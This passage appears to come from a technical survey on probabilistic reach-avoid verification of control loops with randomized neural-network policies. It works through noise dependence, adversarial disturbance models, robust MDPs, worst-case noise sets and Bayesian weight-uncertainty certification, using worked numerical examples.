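$$V_k - \tilde V_k = \int V_{k+1}\,(dK - d\tilde K) + \int \big(V_{k+1} - \tilde V_{k+1}\big)\,d\tilde K.$$

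The first integral is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, and the other is at most the largest difference between the values one step later. At step $N$ there is no difference. Working backwards adds at most $\varepsilon$ per step, so

$$\big|V_0(x) - \tilde V_0(x)\big| \le N\varepsilon.$$

The same argument works if the true law changes over time or depends on earlier events, as long as it always stays within $\varepsilon$ of $K$.

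In the crossing example, moving from independence to the worst case changes the next-state probabilities from 0.58, 0.02 and 0.40 to 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, so $\varepsilon = 0.08$. The allowance for three steps is 0.24, while the actual loss is 0.125. Part of the gap exists because runs that have already crossed or crashed add no further error. Replacing $N$ with the expected number of steps before a run ends gives a tighter allowance. Without a time limit, this number is $1/0.6$, so the allowance is $0.08/0.6 = 0.133$, which equals the actual loss from 0.967 to 0.833.

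We can also find $\varepsilon$ from the noise itself. The next state is a function of the state, the controller's draws and the disturbance, so its distribution is no further from the assumed one than the joint distribution of the noise is from independence. In the roadside example, the joint distribution of speed and ice is 0.16 from independence in the worst case. This is twice the distance for the next state, because ice doesn't affect a slow attempt.

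The allowance is useful only when the dependence is very small. In the Gaussian example with perfect correlation, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.16 at $x = 0$, where it is largest, so the allowance exceeds 1 from the seventh step. For the allowance to stay within 0.01 over 100 steps, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.0001. Measuring a dependence that small would take millions of recorded steps, so the case for independence usually has to rest on the system's design, such as a random number generator that shares nothing with the plant.

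### Dependence over time

The plant's noise can be independent of the controller's draws at each step and still depend on its own past, as when a gust of wind lasts longer than one control step. Such noise is called coloured, and noise that is independent from step to step is called white. The controller's noise can be coloured too, if the controller holds one sample for several steps to make the motion smoother.

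Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, use independence over time when they bound the distance between a noisy run and the noise-free run with the same start and inputs. If the dynamics carry the current gap forward to $\beta$ and the new noise is $\eta$, the squared distance at the next step is

$$\|\beta\|^2 + \|\eta\|^2 + 2\langle \beta, \eta\rangle.$$

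The new noise is independent of everything that produced $\beta$, so the last term has expectation zero and drops out. For the Gaussian loop with its weight fixed at $-0.5$, the bound on the expected squared distance approaches $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$, which corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of about 0.58.

Now suppose the disturbance has the same distribution at each step as before, with standard deviation 0.4, but a correlation of 0.8 from one step to the next. The dropped term is no longer zero, because a gust that has pushed the vehicle away is likely to push it the same way again. The expected squared distance approaches 0.62, above the bound of 1/3, and the chance that the vehicle is outside $|x| \le 2$ at a late step rises from about 0.0005 to 0.011.

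Adding the disturbance to the state repairs this:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 0.3z_{k} + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = 0.8v_k + 0.24\,z'_{k},$$

with $z_k$ and $z'_k$ fresh and independent at each step. The pair $(x,v)$ is a Markov chain, so the backward recursion applies to it. The controller does not need to observe $v$. It goes on reading $x$, and the verifier averages the final values over the distribution of the initial $v$. The price is an extra dimension, as it is for weights that the controller draws once and keeps.

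Coloured noise does not always change the reach-avoid probabilities. In the crossing example, they would stay the same even if the ice lasted for a whole run. The vehicle waits with probability 0.4 whether or not the road is icy, so knowing that it is still waiting gives no information about the ice.

### An environment that chooses

So far the disturbance has followed some fixed law. A more cautious model treats the environment as an adversary that chooses the disturbance, or its distribution, to do the most harm. The result then depends on what the adversary can observe.

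Suppose a vehicle has to pass a barrier through a left or a right gap, and the environment blocks one of them. The controller picks each gap with probability 0.5. If the environment chooses without seeing which gap the controller has sampled, the vehicle hits the block with probability 0.5. If it sees the sampled action first, the vehicle hits the block with probability 1. A controller that always picks the same gap fails with probability 1 even if the environment doesn't see the action, because an environment that knows the policy can predict it.

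*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an equivalent matching game in several examples. If the controller plays the first action with probability $x$ and the environment chooses $p$, the probability of success is $xp + (1-x)(1-p)$. The environment can reduce this to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, so the controller does best with $x = 1/2$, which guarantees a success probability of 0.5.

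For a policy with finitely many actions, the two cases differ in the order of the average and the worst case. With the value function $V$ for the next step, they are

$$\inf_{T} \sum_u \pi(u \mid x) \int V(x')\,T(dx' \mid x,u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\, \inf_{T} \int V(x')\,T(dx' \mid x,u).$$

In the left-hand expression, the environment picks one plant kernel for all the actions before the controller samples. In the right-hand expression, it picks a kernel separately for each action, so the value is never larger than the left-hand value. A lower bound for an environment that observes the action is therefore also valid for one that does not. In the barrier example, using this more conservative bound reduces the guaranteed probability of success from 0.5 to 0.

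The same distinction appears in robust Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and the controller is designed for the worst case in that set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied these models in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* because the solutions of ordinary MDPs are sensitive to the transition probabilities, which have to be estimated.

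The set is state-rectangular if the environment can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices in other states. It is state-action-rectangular if the environment can also choose independently for each action. Grand-Clément shows that the state-rectangular model, with a convex set, corresponds to a game in which the controller and the environment move at the same time. The state-action-rectangular model corresponds to a game in which the environment moves after the controller.

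Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shop that orders stock each day. The environment can reasonably change the distribution of demand based on the current stock, but not based on today's order. A state-rectangular model can include this limit, but a state-action-rectangular model cannot, because its environment may choose low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one. Wang and colleagues credit Wiesemann and colleagues with showing that the best policy in a state-rectangular model may need to be random, as it does at the barrier.

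Rectangular models are popular partly because they are easier to compute. For a fixed policy and a state-rectangular set, the environment's problem is an ordinary MDP whose actions are the allowed transition probabilities. For general sets, Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst case for even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. But rectangular sets can be too pessimistic when the same cause affects many states. The same unknown road surface might determine the braking distance at every speed, yet a rectangular model lets the environment choose a different surface for each. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds the transition probabilities from a smaller number of shared factors, which the environment chooses separately, and gives an iterative algorithm for evaluating a policy.

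### What reach-avoid methods let the environment see

Lavaei and colleagues describe a 2011 framework that treats reach-avoid as a zero-sum game where the controller maximises the probability of success and a rational adversary minimises it. Ding and colleagues published a fuller version in 2013. Zhong and colleagues study games with both independent noise and an adversarial input, and let the adversary see the controller's action. They call this crucial for the existence of deterministic policies. If the environment responds to each action separately, a random policy's value is an average of its actions' values, so it cannot exceed the value of the best action.

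In *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024), the adversary also sets the conditional distribution of the disturbance from a history that includes the current action, while the controller's history ends with the current state.

Chen and colleagues apply this approach to reach-avoid. Their environment sees the state and the action, then chooses the disturbance's distribution from a Wasserstein ball. The ball contains every distribution within a set distance of a nominal one, where distance depends on how much probability must be moved and how far. The method gives the ordinary average over the nominal distribution when the radius is zero and the worst single disturbance when the radius is unlimited. The environment may represent a real opponent or a true distribution that is fixed but unknown. In the second case the bound is conservative,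 because the model allows a new distribution at every step. Chen and colleagues allow this because requiring one fixed distribution for the whole run would make the problem intractable.

Their controller is deterministic, so letting the disturbance depend on the action as well as the state does not change the worst case. For a policy that samples its actions, taking the worst case for each action and then averaging over the actions gives a valid lower bound. This bound also holds when the controller's draws and the plant's noise are dependent, provided the ambiguity ball contains the disturbance's true distribution given the state and the action.

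At the roadside, suppose the nominal chance of ice is 0.1 and distance is the amount of probability moved between "dry" and "icy". A radius of 0.05 allows an ice probability of 0.15 and guarantees $1 - 0.2 \times 0.15/0.6 = 0.95$ without a time limit. Covering the worst Fréchet case, in which half of the fast attempts meet ice, requires a radius of 0.4 and lowers the guarantee to 0.833. A ball that covers the measurement error in the overall ice rate may be far too small to cover dependence.

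### Reacting to past noise

An environment that cannot react to the controller's current noise draw may still react to earlier ones. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) analyses this for an adversary that alters the controller's observations rather than the plant. At each step, the controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation before choosing an action. The adversary also perturbs the observations, and the $\ell_2$ norm of its perturbations over the whole run can be at most $B$. It can base each perturbation on the states, actions and noisy observations so far.

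For a single decision, such as classifying an image, an existing guarantee compares the noisy inputs with and without the attack. Both are Gaussian with the same shape, and the attack only shifts the centre. Over several steps, the perturbation at one step can depend on the noise from the step before, so the whole sequence of observations need not be Gaussian and the guarantee does not apply.

To repair it, Kumar and colleagues show that an adversary gains nothing by randomising. They then prove that the probability of success under any adaptive attack is at least as high as a worst-case value, obtained when the adversary spends its whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. That attack is a plain shift of a Gaussian, so the bound is easy to calculate. If the controller succeeds with probability $p$ without an attack, it succeeds with probability at least

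$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

under attack, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. For $p = 0.95$ and a budget equal to $\sigma$, this is 0.74. In their experiments on the game Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average performance was higher than the performance they observed for undefended controllers under a practical attack.

Their proof still requires the controller's current noise to be fresh and independent of the adversary's choice. Past noise matters because all the steps share one budget, so the adversary can save the budget for when earlier draws have left the controller in a weak position. Rectangular sets have no shared budget, and the environment has the same options in a given state whatever happened before. For a stationary policy and discounted rewards, Grand-Clément shows that a worst-case environment can follow a rule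 that depends only on the current state. With a finite horizon, the worst choice may also depend on the time remaining. But if the controller keeps the same weights for the whole run, its past actions reveal something about them, and an environment that remembers those actions can do more harm than one that does not.

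## Treating policy randomness as a worst-case disturbance

Verification can also treat the controller's own randomness as a worst-case disturbance, by ignoring the probability of each action and assuming that an adversary picks the most harmful one. This gives a valid lower bound on the reach-avoid probability and lets tools built for bounded, non-random disturbances handle a policy that samples its actions. However, it discards the action probabilities, which are already available because the network outputs them.

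### Enclosing the noise in a set

A Gaussian policy can produce any action, so a worst-case bound over every possible action would usually be useless. The verifier therefore restricts the adversary to a set of likely actions.

1. For each state $x$, choose a set $E(x)$ that contains the policy's action with probability at least $1-\eta$.
2. Find the lowest probability of success when the adversary may pick any action in $E(x)$ at every step.
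3. Multiply by $(1-\eta)^N$, which is a lower bound on the probability that all $N$ actions stay in their sets.

To see why this works, let $g(u)$ be the probability of success after action $u$. The average of $g$ under the policy is at least the contribution from $E(x)$, and that is at least $1-\eta$ times the smallest value of $g$ on $E(x)$. Applying this at every step of the backward recursion gives

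$$W_N = \mathbf 1_G, \qquad W_k(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x) + \mathbf 1_S(x)\,(1-\eta)\inf_{u \in E(x)} \int W_{k+1}(x')\,T(dx' \mid x,u),$$

and $W_0(x) \le P_N(x)$. The recursion is at least as good as multiplying once at the end, because a run that reaches the goal early pays the factor $1-\eta$ for fewer steps.

If the policy has finitely many actions, $E(x)$ can contain all of them and $\eta$ is zero. For a Gaussian policy with a one-dimensional action, an interval of three standard deviations on either side of the mean has probability 0.9973. Over 100 steps the factor is $0.9973^{100} = 0.763$, so the recipe cannot prove a bound above 0.763 even if the adversary cannot cause a failure. A bound of 0.99 over 100 steps needs intervals of at least 3.9 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and wider intervals give the adversary more actions to choose from.

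### What the adversary sees

The adversary may have to pick the action before it sees the current plant disturbance, which is the uninformed worst case, or it may pick after seeing the disturbance, which is the informed worst case. We can rank these against plain averaging. Fix a state $x$, let $U$ be a set that contains the policy's action with probability one, and let $h(x')$ be the probability of failure from the next state $x'$. Write $H(u,v) = h(f(x,u,v))$. Then

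$$\int\!\!\int H\,\mu(dv)\,\pi(du \mid x) \;\le\; \sup_{u \in U}\int H(u,v)\,\mu(dv) \;\le\; \int \sup_{u \in U} H(u,v)\,\mu(dv) \;\le\; \sup_{u \in U,\,v} H(u,v).$$

The four terms, from left to right, are the failure probability averaged over actions, the uninformed worst case, the informed worst case, and the worst case over the action and the disturbance together. The left-hand inequality holds because an average over actions cannot exceed the supremum over actions. For the middle inequality, $H(u,v)$ for any fixed action $u$ is at most the supremum over actions at every $v$, so its average over $v$ is at most the average of that supremum. This bound holds for every $u$, so it also holds for the supremum of the averages over $u$. The right-hand inequality holds because an average over $v$ cannot exceed the supremum over $v$.

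The same order holds for whole runs. In all four calculations, a larger failure probability at the next step never lowers the failure probability at the current step, so working backwards from the last step preserves the inequalities.

### The crossing example

At the roadside, the policy goes fast with probability 0.2 and the road is icy with probability 0.1. The table gives the reach-avoid probability that each treatment guarantees.

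| Treatment of the vehicle's speed | Within three steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 0.905 | 0.967 |
| Uninformed worst case | 0.875 | 0.900 |
| Informed worst case | 0.744 | 0.818 |
| Worst case over speed and road | 0 | 0 |

With no time limit, a vehicle that always goes slow eventually gets across, so the uninformed adversary goes fast immediately, which leaves a 0.9 chance of crossing. With only three steps, the adversary does more harm by always going slow and letting time run out.

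The informed adversary goes fast on ice and slow on a dry road. At each step the vehicle crashes with probability 0.1, crosses with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and waits with probability 0.45. The limiting value is $0.45/0.55 = 0.818$. An adversary that also controls the road makes it icy and goes fast, causing a crash on the first attempt.

When ice and speed are dependent, the true probability can be as low as 0.833, so the uninformed bound of 0.90 can be false, because it averages over the ice as if speed were chosen independently of it. The informed bound covers dependence because an adversary that can react to the ice can produce any correlation between ice and speed. More generally, the informed bound requires only that the current disturbance still has distribution $\mu$, whatever has happened in the run so far.

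The figure of 0.8 in the previous section is below the informed bound because, in that case, the ice and the even chance in a slow attempt also depend on each other. The plant disturbance then no longer has the distribution that the bound assumes. If those two are independent, the worst possible dependence on the vehicle's speed gives exactly 0.818.

If $E(x)$ does not contain every action, dependence between the action and the disturbance also changes the recipe's last step. Multiplying by $1-\eta$ assumes that whether the action leaves the set is independent of the disturbance. Without that assumption, the verifier has to subtract $\eta$ from the informed bound at each step.

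A worst-case bound also does not account for how rarely the policy takes a bad action. If the vehicle goes fast with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.2, its true limiting reach-avoid probability is 0.99998, but the uninformed bound with both speeds in the set is still 0.90. Leaving "fast" out of the set and counting every fast attempt as a failure gives $W = 0.9999\,(0.5 + 0.5W)$, so $W = 0.9998$. This works poorly for the original vehicle, where $W = 0.8\,(0.5+0.5W)$ gives 0.667.

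### Boxes around Gaussian noise

In the Gaussian example, a vehicle at $x = 2$ moves to

$$x' = 1 + 0.2z_1 + 0.3z_2 + 0.4z_3,$$

where the independent standard Gaussian numbers $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ come from the weight, the action noise and the plant. The requirement is that $x'$ stay between $-2$ and 2. Each box below holds one source within three standard deviations.

| Sources in boxes | Guaranteed probability of staying |
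|---|---|
| None | 0.968 |
| Action noise | 0.587 |
| Action noise and weight | 0.105 |
| Action noise, weight and plant | 0 |

If only the action noise is boxed, the adversary adds 0.9 and moves the mean from 1 to 1.9. The remaining noise has standard deviation 0.447, so the vehicle stays below 2 with probability 0.588, and multiplying by 0.9973 gives 0.587. Boxing the weight as well adds another 0.6 and moves the mean to 2.5, outside the allowed region, so only a helpful plant disturbance can bring the vehicle back. If the plant disturbance is boxed too, $x'$ can reach 3.7 and the guarantee is zero.

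An informed adversary, which sees the disturbance before choosing, does no better here than an uninformed one to three decimal places. This is because pushing outwards is the most harmful choice for almost every value of the disturbance. The two treatments differ at the roadside because the most harmful speed changes with the ice.

When all three sources are treated as worst-case disturbances within their boxes, the guaranteed probability of staying within the limits is zero from every starting state. Even at $x = 0$, the action noise and the plant disturbance can add up to $0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1$. The true probability from $x = 0$ is 0.99994.

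Better sets recover part of the loss. A single box around the controller's total error, $0.2z_1 + 0.3z_2$, gives 0.418, compared with 0.105 for separate boxes, because the adversary can no longer push both terms to their limits at once. If only the action noise is put in a set, a one-sided set that excludes values more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean gives 0.831, the best result possible with any single set.

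The remaining gap exists because the recipe is a form of Markov's inequality. Let $g(e)$ be the probability of staying after action noise $e$. For any threshold $t$, the average of $g$ is at least $t$ times the probability that $g(e) \ge t$. With a single set, the verifier replaces every value of $g$ on that set by one threshold. With several sets, it can take the worst case within each, weight it by the set's probability, and add the results. Cutting the action noise at $-3$, 0, 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations gives four intervals and a bound of 0.937, much closer to the true 0.968.

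### Growth over many steps

The worst-case bound becomes more conservative over time because the adversary can push in the same direction at every step. With the weight fixed at $-0.5$ and the sum of the action noise and the plant disturbance limited to a magnitude of 1.5 (three standard deviations), the adversary can move the state from $x = 0$ to 1.5 after one step and 2.25 after two. The method therefore guarantees a probability of at least 0.9973 of staying within 2 for one step but gives no guarantee for two steps, although the true two-step probability is about 0.9996.

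Liu and colleagues quantify this effect in their 2024 paper on reachability. Their system is

$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t,u_t,t) + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is an input from a bounded set and $w_t$ is random with mean zero. They require $w_t$ to be sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. All bounded noise with mean zero qualifies. They also require a constant $L$ such that $f$ never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor $L$.

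Let $x_t$ be the noise-free run with the same start and inputs. For constant $L \neq 1$ and $\sigma$, their theorem states that at any given time $t$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|X_t - x_t\| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{L^{2t}-1}{L^2-1}}\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2\log(1/\delta)},$$

where $n$ is the dimension of the state, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are constants that depend on one adjustable parameter. When $L = 1$, the first square root becomes $\sqrt t$.

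For comparison, they also derive a bound by the worst-case recipe. It encloses each $w_t$ in a ball that it leaves with probability at most $\delta/t$, so that all $t$ draws stay inside with probability at least $1-\delta$, and then assumes the most harmful direction at every step. This gives

$$\|X_t - x_t\| \le \sigma\,\frac{L^t-1}{L-1}\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2\log(t/\delta)}.$$

When $L = 1$, the fraction is $t$. Errors then neither shrink nor grow between steps. The worst-case bound grows roughly like $t$, while the averaged bound grows like $\sqrt t$.

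The square root appears because the variances of the noise add across steps, whereas the worst-case calculation adds the distances themselves. The proof uses an energy function, the average of $e^{\lambda\langle \ell, x\rangle}$ over all directions $\ell$ of unit length. In one dimension this is the hyperbolic cosine of $\lambda x$. The function depends only on the length of $x$ and increases with it, so the dynamics cannot raise it when $L = 1$. Adding independent sub-Gaussian noise multiplies its expected value by at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. After $t$ steps the factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2 t/2}$, the same as for one draw with variance $\sigma^2 t$, so the typical distance grows as $\sigma\sqrt{t}$.

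An energy of this kind also gives a much tighter bound for small $\delta$ than the expected squared distance does. Its bound grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, while applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance gives a bound that grows like $\sqrt{1/\delta}$. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, these factors are about 3.7 and 1,000.

A vehicle that follows $x' = x + e + v$ has no tendency to return to its target. If the total noise at each step has standard deviation 0.5, the exact 99% limit on the vehicle's distance from its start after 100 steps is 12.9. The theorem gives 21.7 with its adjustable parameter at 0.1. The worst-case bound gives 275, which the vehicle would reach only if all 100 draws were extreme and on the same side.

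The penalty stays moderate if the loop corrects errors ($L < 1$). Ignoring the logarithms, the ratio of the two bounds then approaches $\sqrt{(1+L)/(1-L)}$, which is 1.7 for $L = 0.5$ and 4.4 for $L = 0.9$. For $L > 1$, the ratio approaches $\sqrt{(L+1)/(L-1)}$, but both bounds grow exponentially.

If the plant responds linearly to the action, with $x' = a(x) + Bu + v$ and $u = m(x) + e$, the action noise $e$ can be included in the random term as $w = Be + v$. In the worst-case treatment, the verifier instead bounds $e$ within a box and treats it as part of the bounded input $u_t$. For the vehicle that does not return to its target, a bound of 0.9 allows a drift of 90 over 100 steps, whereas the same noise treated as random contributes a standard deviation of 3.

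Weight uncertainty is harder to fit into the theorem, which lets the noise level vary only with time. In the Gaussian example, weight uncertainty contributes $0.1x\,z_1$, which grows with the state, so a verifier would need a separate argument that the state stays bounded. A policy that chooses between "fast" and "slow" also does not fit unless the plant's response is linear in the choice.

The theorem covers a single time, but safety concerns the whole run. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) extends the analysis to whole trajectories by finding a radius for each time such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the random run always stays within these radii of the noise-free run. If the noise-free run stays inside the safe set shrunk by these radii, the random run is safe with at least that probability. In discrete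 time, splitting $\delta$ among the steps gives such radii, but they can be conservative over long horizons. The paper instead tracks an energy function along the run, and it combines the two methods for loops that strictly shrink errors.

### Finding safe starting states with bounded sets

Enclosing noise in a set also gives a practical way to find states from which a system can succeed. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (Gleason, Vinod and Oishi, 2018) does this for a plant with additive noise and a controller that the method chooses. The state must stay in a target tube, a sequence of sets $\mathcal T_0, \dots, \mathcal T_N$ where the state has to be in $\mathcal T_k$ at each step $k$. A reach-avoid problem becomes a tube whose last set is the goal and whose other sets are the safe region. The state must be in the goal at step $N$, so a run that reaches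 the goal earlier but has left it by then fails.

To find states with success probability at least $\alpha$, the method uses a bounded set $\mathcal E$ that contains each disturbance with probability $\alpha^{1/N}$. It computes the states from which some controller keeps the run in the tube for every disturbance in $\mathcal E$. From these states, that controller succeeds whenever all $N$ disturbances lie in $\mathcal E$. The disturbances are independent and identically distributed, so this happens with probability $(\alpha^{1/N})^N = \alpha$. The proof counts all other runs as failures, so the success probability is at least $\alpha$.

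The computation works backwards from $\mathcal T_N$, using sets instead of probabilities. At each earlier step it shrinks the current set so that no disturbance in $\mathcal E$ can push a state from the shrunken set out of the original. It then finds the states that some input can send into the shrunken set, and keeps those that lie in $\mathcal T_k$. It doesn't need a grid over the states. For a given policy that samples its actions, every action in an enclosing set would have to send the state into the shrunken set, which leaves fewer states.

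In one test, Gleason and colleagues kept the position and velocity of a simple moving object within limits for five steps with probability 0.8. Each disturbance then needs to be in $\mathcal E$ with probability $0.8^{1/5} = 0.956$. Computing both the inner and outer approximations of the set of good states took 0.98 seconds in total, while dynamic programming took 8.16 seconds on a 41 by 41 grid and 59.76 seconds on an 82 by 82 grid. Both approximations were conservative, though earlier work by the same group showed the inner one approaching the grid solution as the noise variance falls.

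They also reduce conservatism by repeating the calculation with several disturbance sets and taking the union of the results. This is valid because each result contains only good states. The set operations limit the method to moderate dimensions. With a single box as the disturbance set, they handled a chain of six integrators, but with three boxes or an approximate ellipsoid they could not go beyond four. For a four-dimensional spacecraft docking problem, the inner approximation took 14.5 seconds.

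### Ignoring the policy, or keeping only its likeliest action

Gross and Spieker compared sampled actions with the most likely action. They also checked each game without the policy, allowing every action, which they call naive monolithic model checking.

| Game and property | Likeliest action only | Sampled actions | Policy ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
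| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Freeway: reaching the far side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In Avoidance, the grid world with two moving obstacles, ignoring the policy raises the computed collision probability from 0.84 to 1.0, which overstates the danger. Keeping only the most likely action can understate it, as happens in Crazy Climber.

Ignoring the policy does not always give a worst case. For Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, the figure of 1.0 means that some way of choosing actions reaches the far side, so it is an upper bound on success. A reach-avoid guarantee would need the minimum over the allowed actions, which Gross and Spieker do not report.

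The baseline is also looser than the uninformed worst case because it includes actions that the policy may never take. Restricting the adversary to actions with positive probability would tighten it in principle, but neural network policies usually assign nonzero probability to every action, and in these games the sampled policy reached as many states as the model without a policy. A useful restriction would probably leave out unlikely actions and account for them through $\eta$.

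Leaving out the policy cut the time for the Avoidance calculation from 1,325 seconds to 2.0. Checking the finished model took a negligible part of either time, so nearly all of the difference comes from building the model, which requires querying the network in every state when the policy is included.

### When the worst case is worth its cost

Engineers often retrain or adjust a policy after verification. The uninformed bound of 0.90 for the crossing holds for every controller that chooses between fast and slow, whatever the probabilities. It also holds if the controller keeps its weights for the whole run or remembers earlier steps, provided that the ice remains independent of its choices. A bound based on the action probabilities covers only the policy with those probabilities. For example, the sampling vehicle crosses within three steps with probability 0.905, but if an engineer replaces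 sampling with the most probable action, the vehicle always goes slow and the probability drops to 0.875. The worst-case bound for three steps is also 0.875, so it still holds.

A worst-case treatment is also the natural choice when a disturbance's distribution is unknown. Liu and colleagues (2025) model two disturbances together, one random with bounded tails and the other bounded with unknown statistics. Their guarantee averages over the first and holds for every possible value of the second. The policy's sampling noise rarely needs worst-case treatment, since the network specifies its distribution exactly. The plant disturbance often does, and modelling errors may too.

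Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) study robot motion planning with deadlines in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They note that methods in their field commonly treat uncertainty as unknown but bounded and reason about the worst case. They consider this overly conservative for unbounded noise, such as sensor or actuator noise, because the method has to allow for extreme and very unlikely events. Action noise affects the plant much as actuator noise does, and its distribution is better known at verification time, so their objection applies more strongly to it.

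Possible dependence between the controller's randomness and the environmental noise is a stronger reason to treat action noise as a worst case. Unlike the averaged and uninformed bounds, the informed bound protects against a shared random seed or a hidden common cause. Where the design rules these out, averaging over the actions gives a better bound. The speed of existing tools may still justify a worst case over short horizons or in loops that correct errors quickly, where it loosens the bound less. Wicker and colleagues, for instance, enclose the plant noise in a bounded set within their backward recursion.

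### Safe weight sets

The same approach works for weight uncertainty. Lechner and colleagues, for example, look for a box of safe weights. Their proof uses an invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the loop cannot leave. The loop must stay in this set for every weight vector in the box, so the proof covers weights that change at each step in the most harmful way. A separate neural network represents the invariant. A solver searches for states that violate the conditions, and training continues on those states until the solver finds none.

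They then avoid the recipe's final multiplication by having the controller reject any weights outside the box. Without rejection, the guarantee must be multiplied by the probability that every draw lands in the box, which depends on how often the controller draws. If the box has probability 0.95, a controller that draws its weights once and keeps them is safe with probability at least 0.95 for the whole run. If it redraws them at every step, the guaranteed probability falls to $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ after ten steps and 0.006 after 100.

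Boxes of weights that contain most of the probability are hard to verify. In a network with 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box that contains 95% of the draws must extend about four standard deviations on either side of each weight's mean, and the adversary can set every weight to its worst value at once. In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) compute a set of safe actions for each state and then search for weights that keep the network's output within it. They report safe weight sets with probability up to 95%, even for a seven-dimensional system, and larger sets on linear benchmarks than an earlier method based on learning an invariant.

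If the plant disturbance is Gaussian, no bounded invariant exists for any controller weights, because the disturbance eventually carries the state out of any bounded set. In his 2022 talk *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, Lechner sorted closed loops by whether the policy and the plant are random. He presented methods for the cases where only one is random and listed the case where both are random as future work.

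## Backward recursion with uncertain weights and plant noise

The alternative to safe weight sets is to average over the weights. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) presents the most developed method that does this and also allows for plant noise. Wicker and colleagues extended it in a 2023 article.

The published method uses a deterministic policy, and its uncertain weights belong to the learned plant model, so it does not verify Bayesian controllers, but the same integral applies to them.

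### From an uncertain model to an uncertain controller

The published loop is $x' = f_w(x,\pi_k(x)) + v$, where $f_w$ is the Bayesian network that models the plant, $\pi_k$ is the policy at step $k$, and $v$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $n$ state dimensions. A Bayesian controller acting on a known plant $f$ gives $x' = f(x,\pi_w(x)) + v$. If $F_w(x)$ stands for everything before the noise, both loops have the kernel

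$$K(B \mid x) = \int \Pr\big[F_w(x) + v \in B\big]\,p(dw).$$

The same backward recursion therefore works for either loop. For a Bayesian controller, the verifier has to bound the network's output and then that output's effect on the plant, which requires a plant equation simple enough to evaluate on intervals. If both the model and the controller are uncertain, $w$ contains both sets of weights.

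### The algorithm

For each region $q$ of the state space and each step $k$, the method computes a lower bound $L_k(q)$ on the probability of success that holds for every state in $q$.

1. Divide the safe region and the goal into small cells. At the final step, give goal cells the value 1 and all other cells the value 0.
2. Go back one step and take a safe cell $q$ outside the goal. Choose a threshold $t$. The published algorithm uses the largest next-step value among the cells near $q$.
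3. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and place a box around it, extending a distance $\rho$ on either side of each weight.
4. Compute a box of states that contains $F_w(x)+\gamma$ for every state $x$ in the cell, every $w$ in the weight box, and every noise vector $\gamma$ with components between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
5. Keep the weight box if every cell that the resulting box touches has a next-step value of at least $t$. Otherwise discard it.
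6. After a fixed number of draws, remove any overlap between the kept boxes and add up their posterior probabilities. Multiply the total by $t$ and by the probability that the noise stays in its box. The result is $L_k(q)$.

Repeating this for every cell and every step gives $L_0$, the bound for the whole run. The bound is valid for any threshold and any choice of weight boxes, though poor choices lower it.

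Step 4 uses interval propagation. If a weight lies in one interval and its input lies in another, their product lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints. Adding these product intervals gives an interval for the neuron's input, and an increasing activation function maps its endpoints to the endpoints of the output interval. Wicker and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as four ordinary evaluations of the network.

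Interval propagation is fast but treats repeated occurrences of a quantity as independent. In the Gaussian example without action noise, the controller is $u = wx$. If $x$ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and $w$ is between $-0.6$ and $-0.4$, the action lies between $-0.66$ and $-0.36$, so interval arithmetic puts $x+u$ between 0.24 and 0.74. The true range of $x+u = (1+w)x$ is 0.36 to 0.66. The wider interval includes cases where $x$ has one value in the plant and another in the controller.

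### The factors in the bound

The general form of the method uses several thresholds $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_p = 1$, and the bound for a safe cell outside the goal is

$$L_k(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} t_{i-1}R_i, \qquad R_i = \eta^n \int_{H_i} p(w \mid \mathcal D)\,dw.$$

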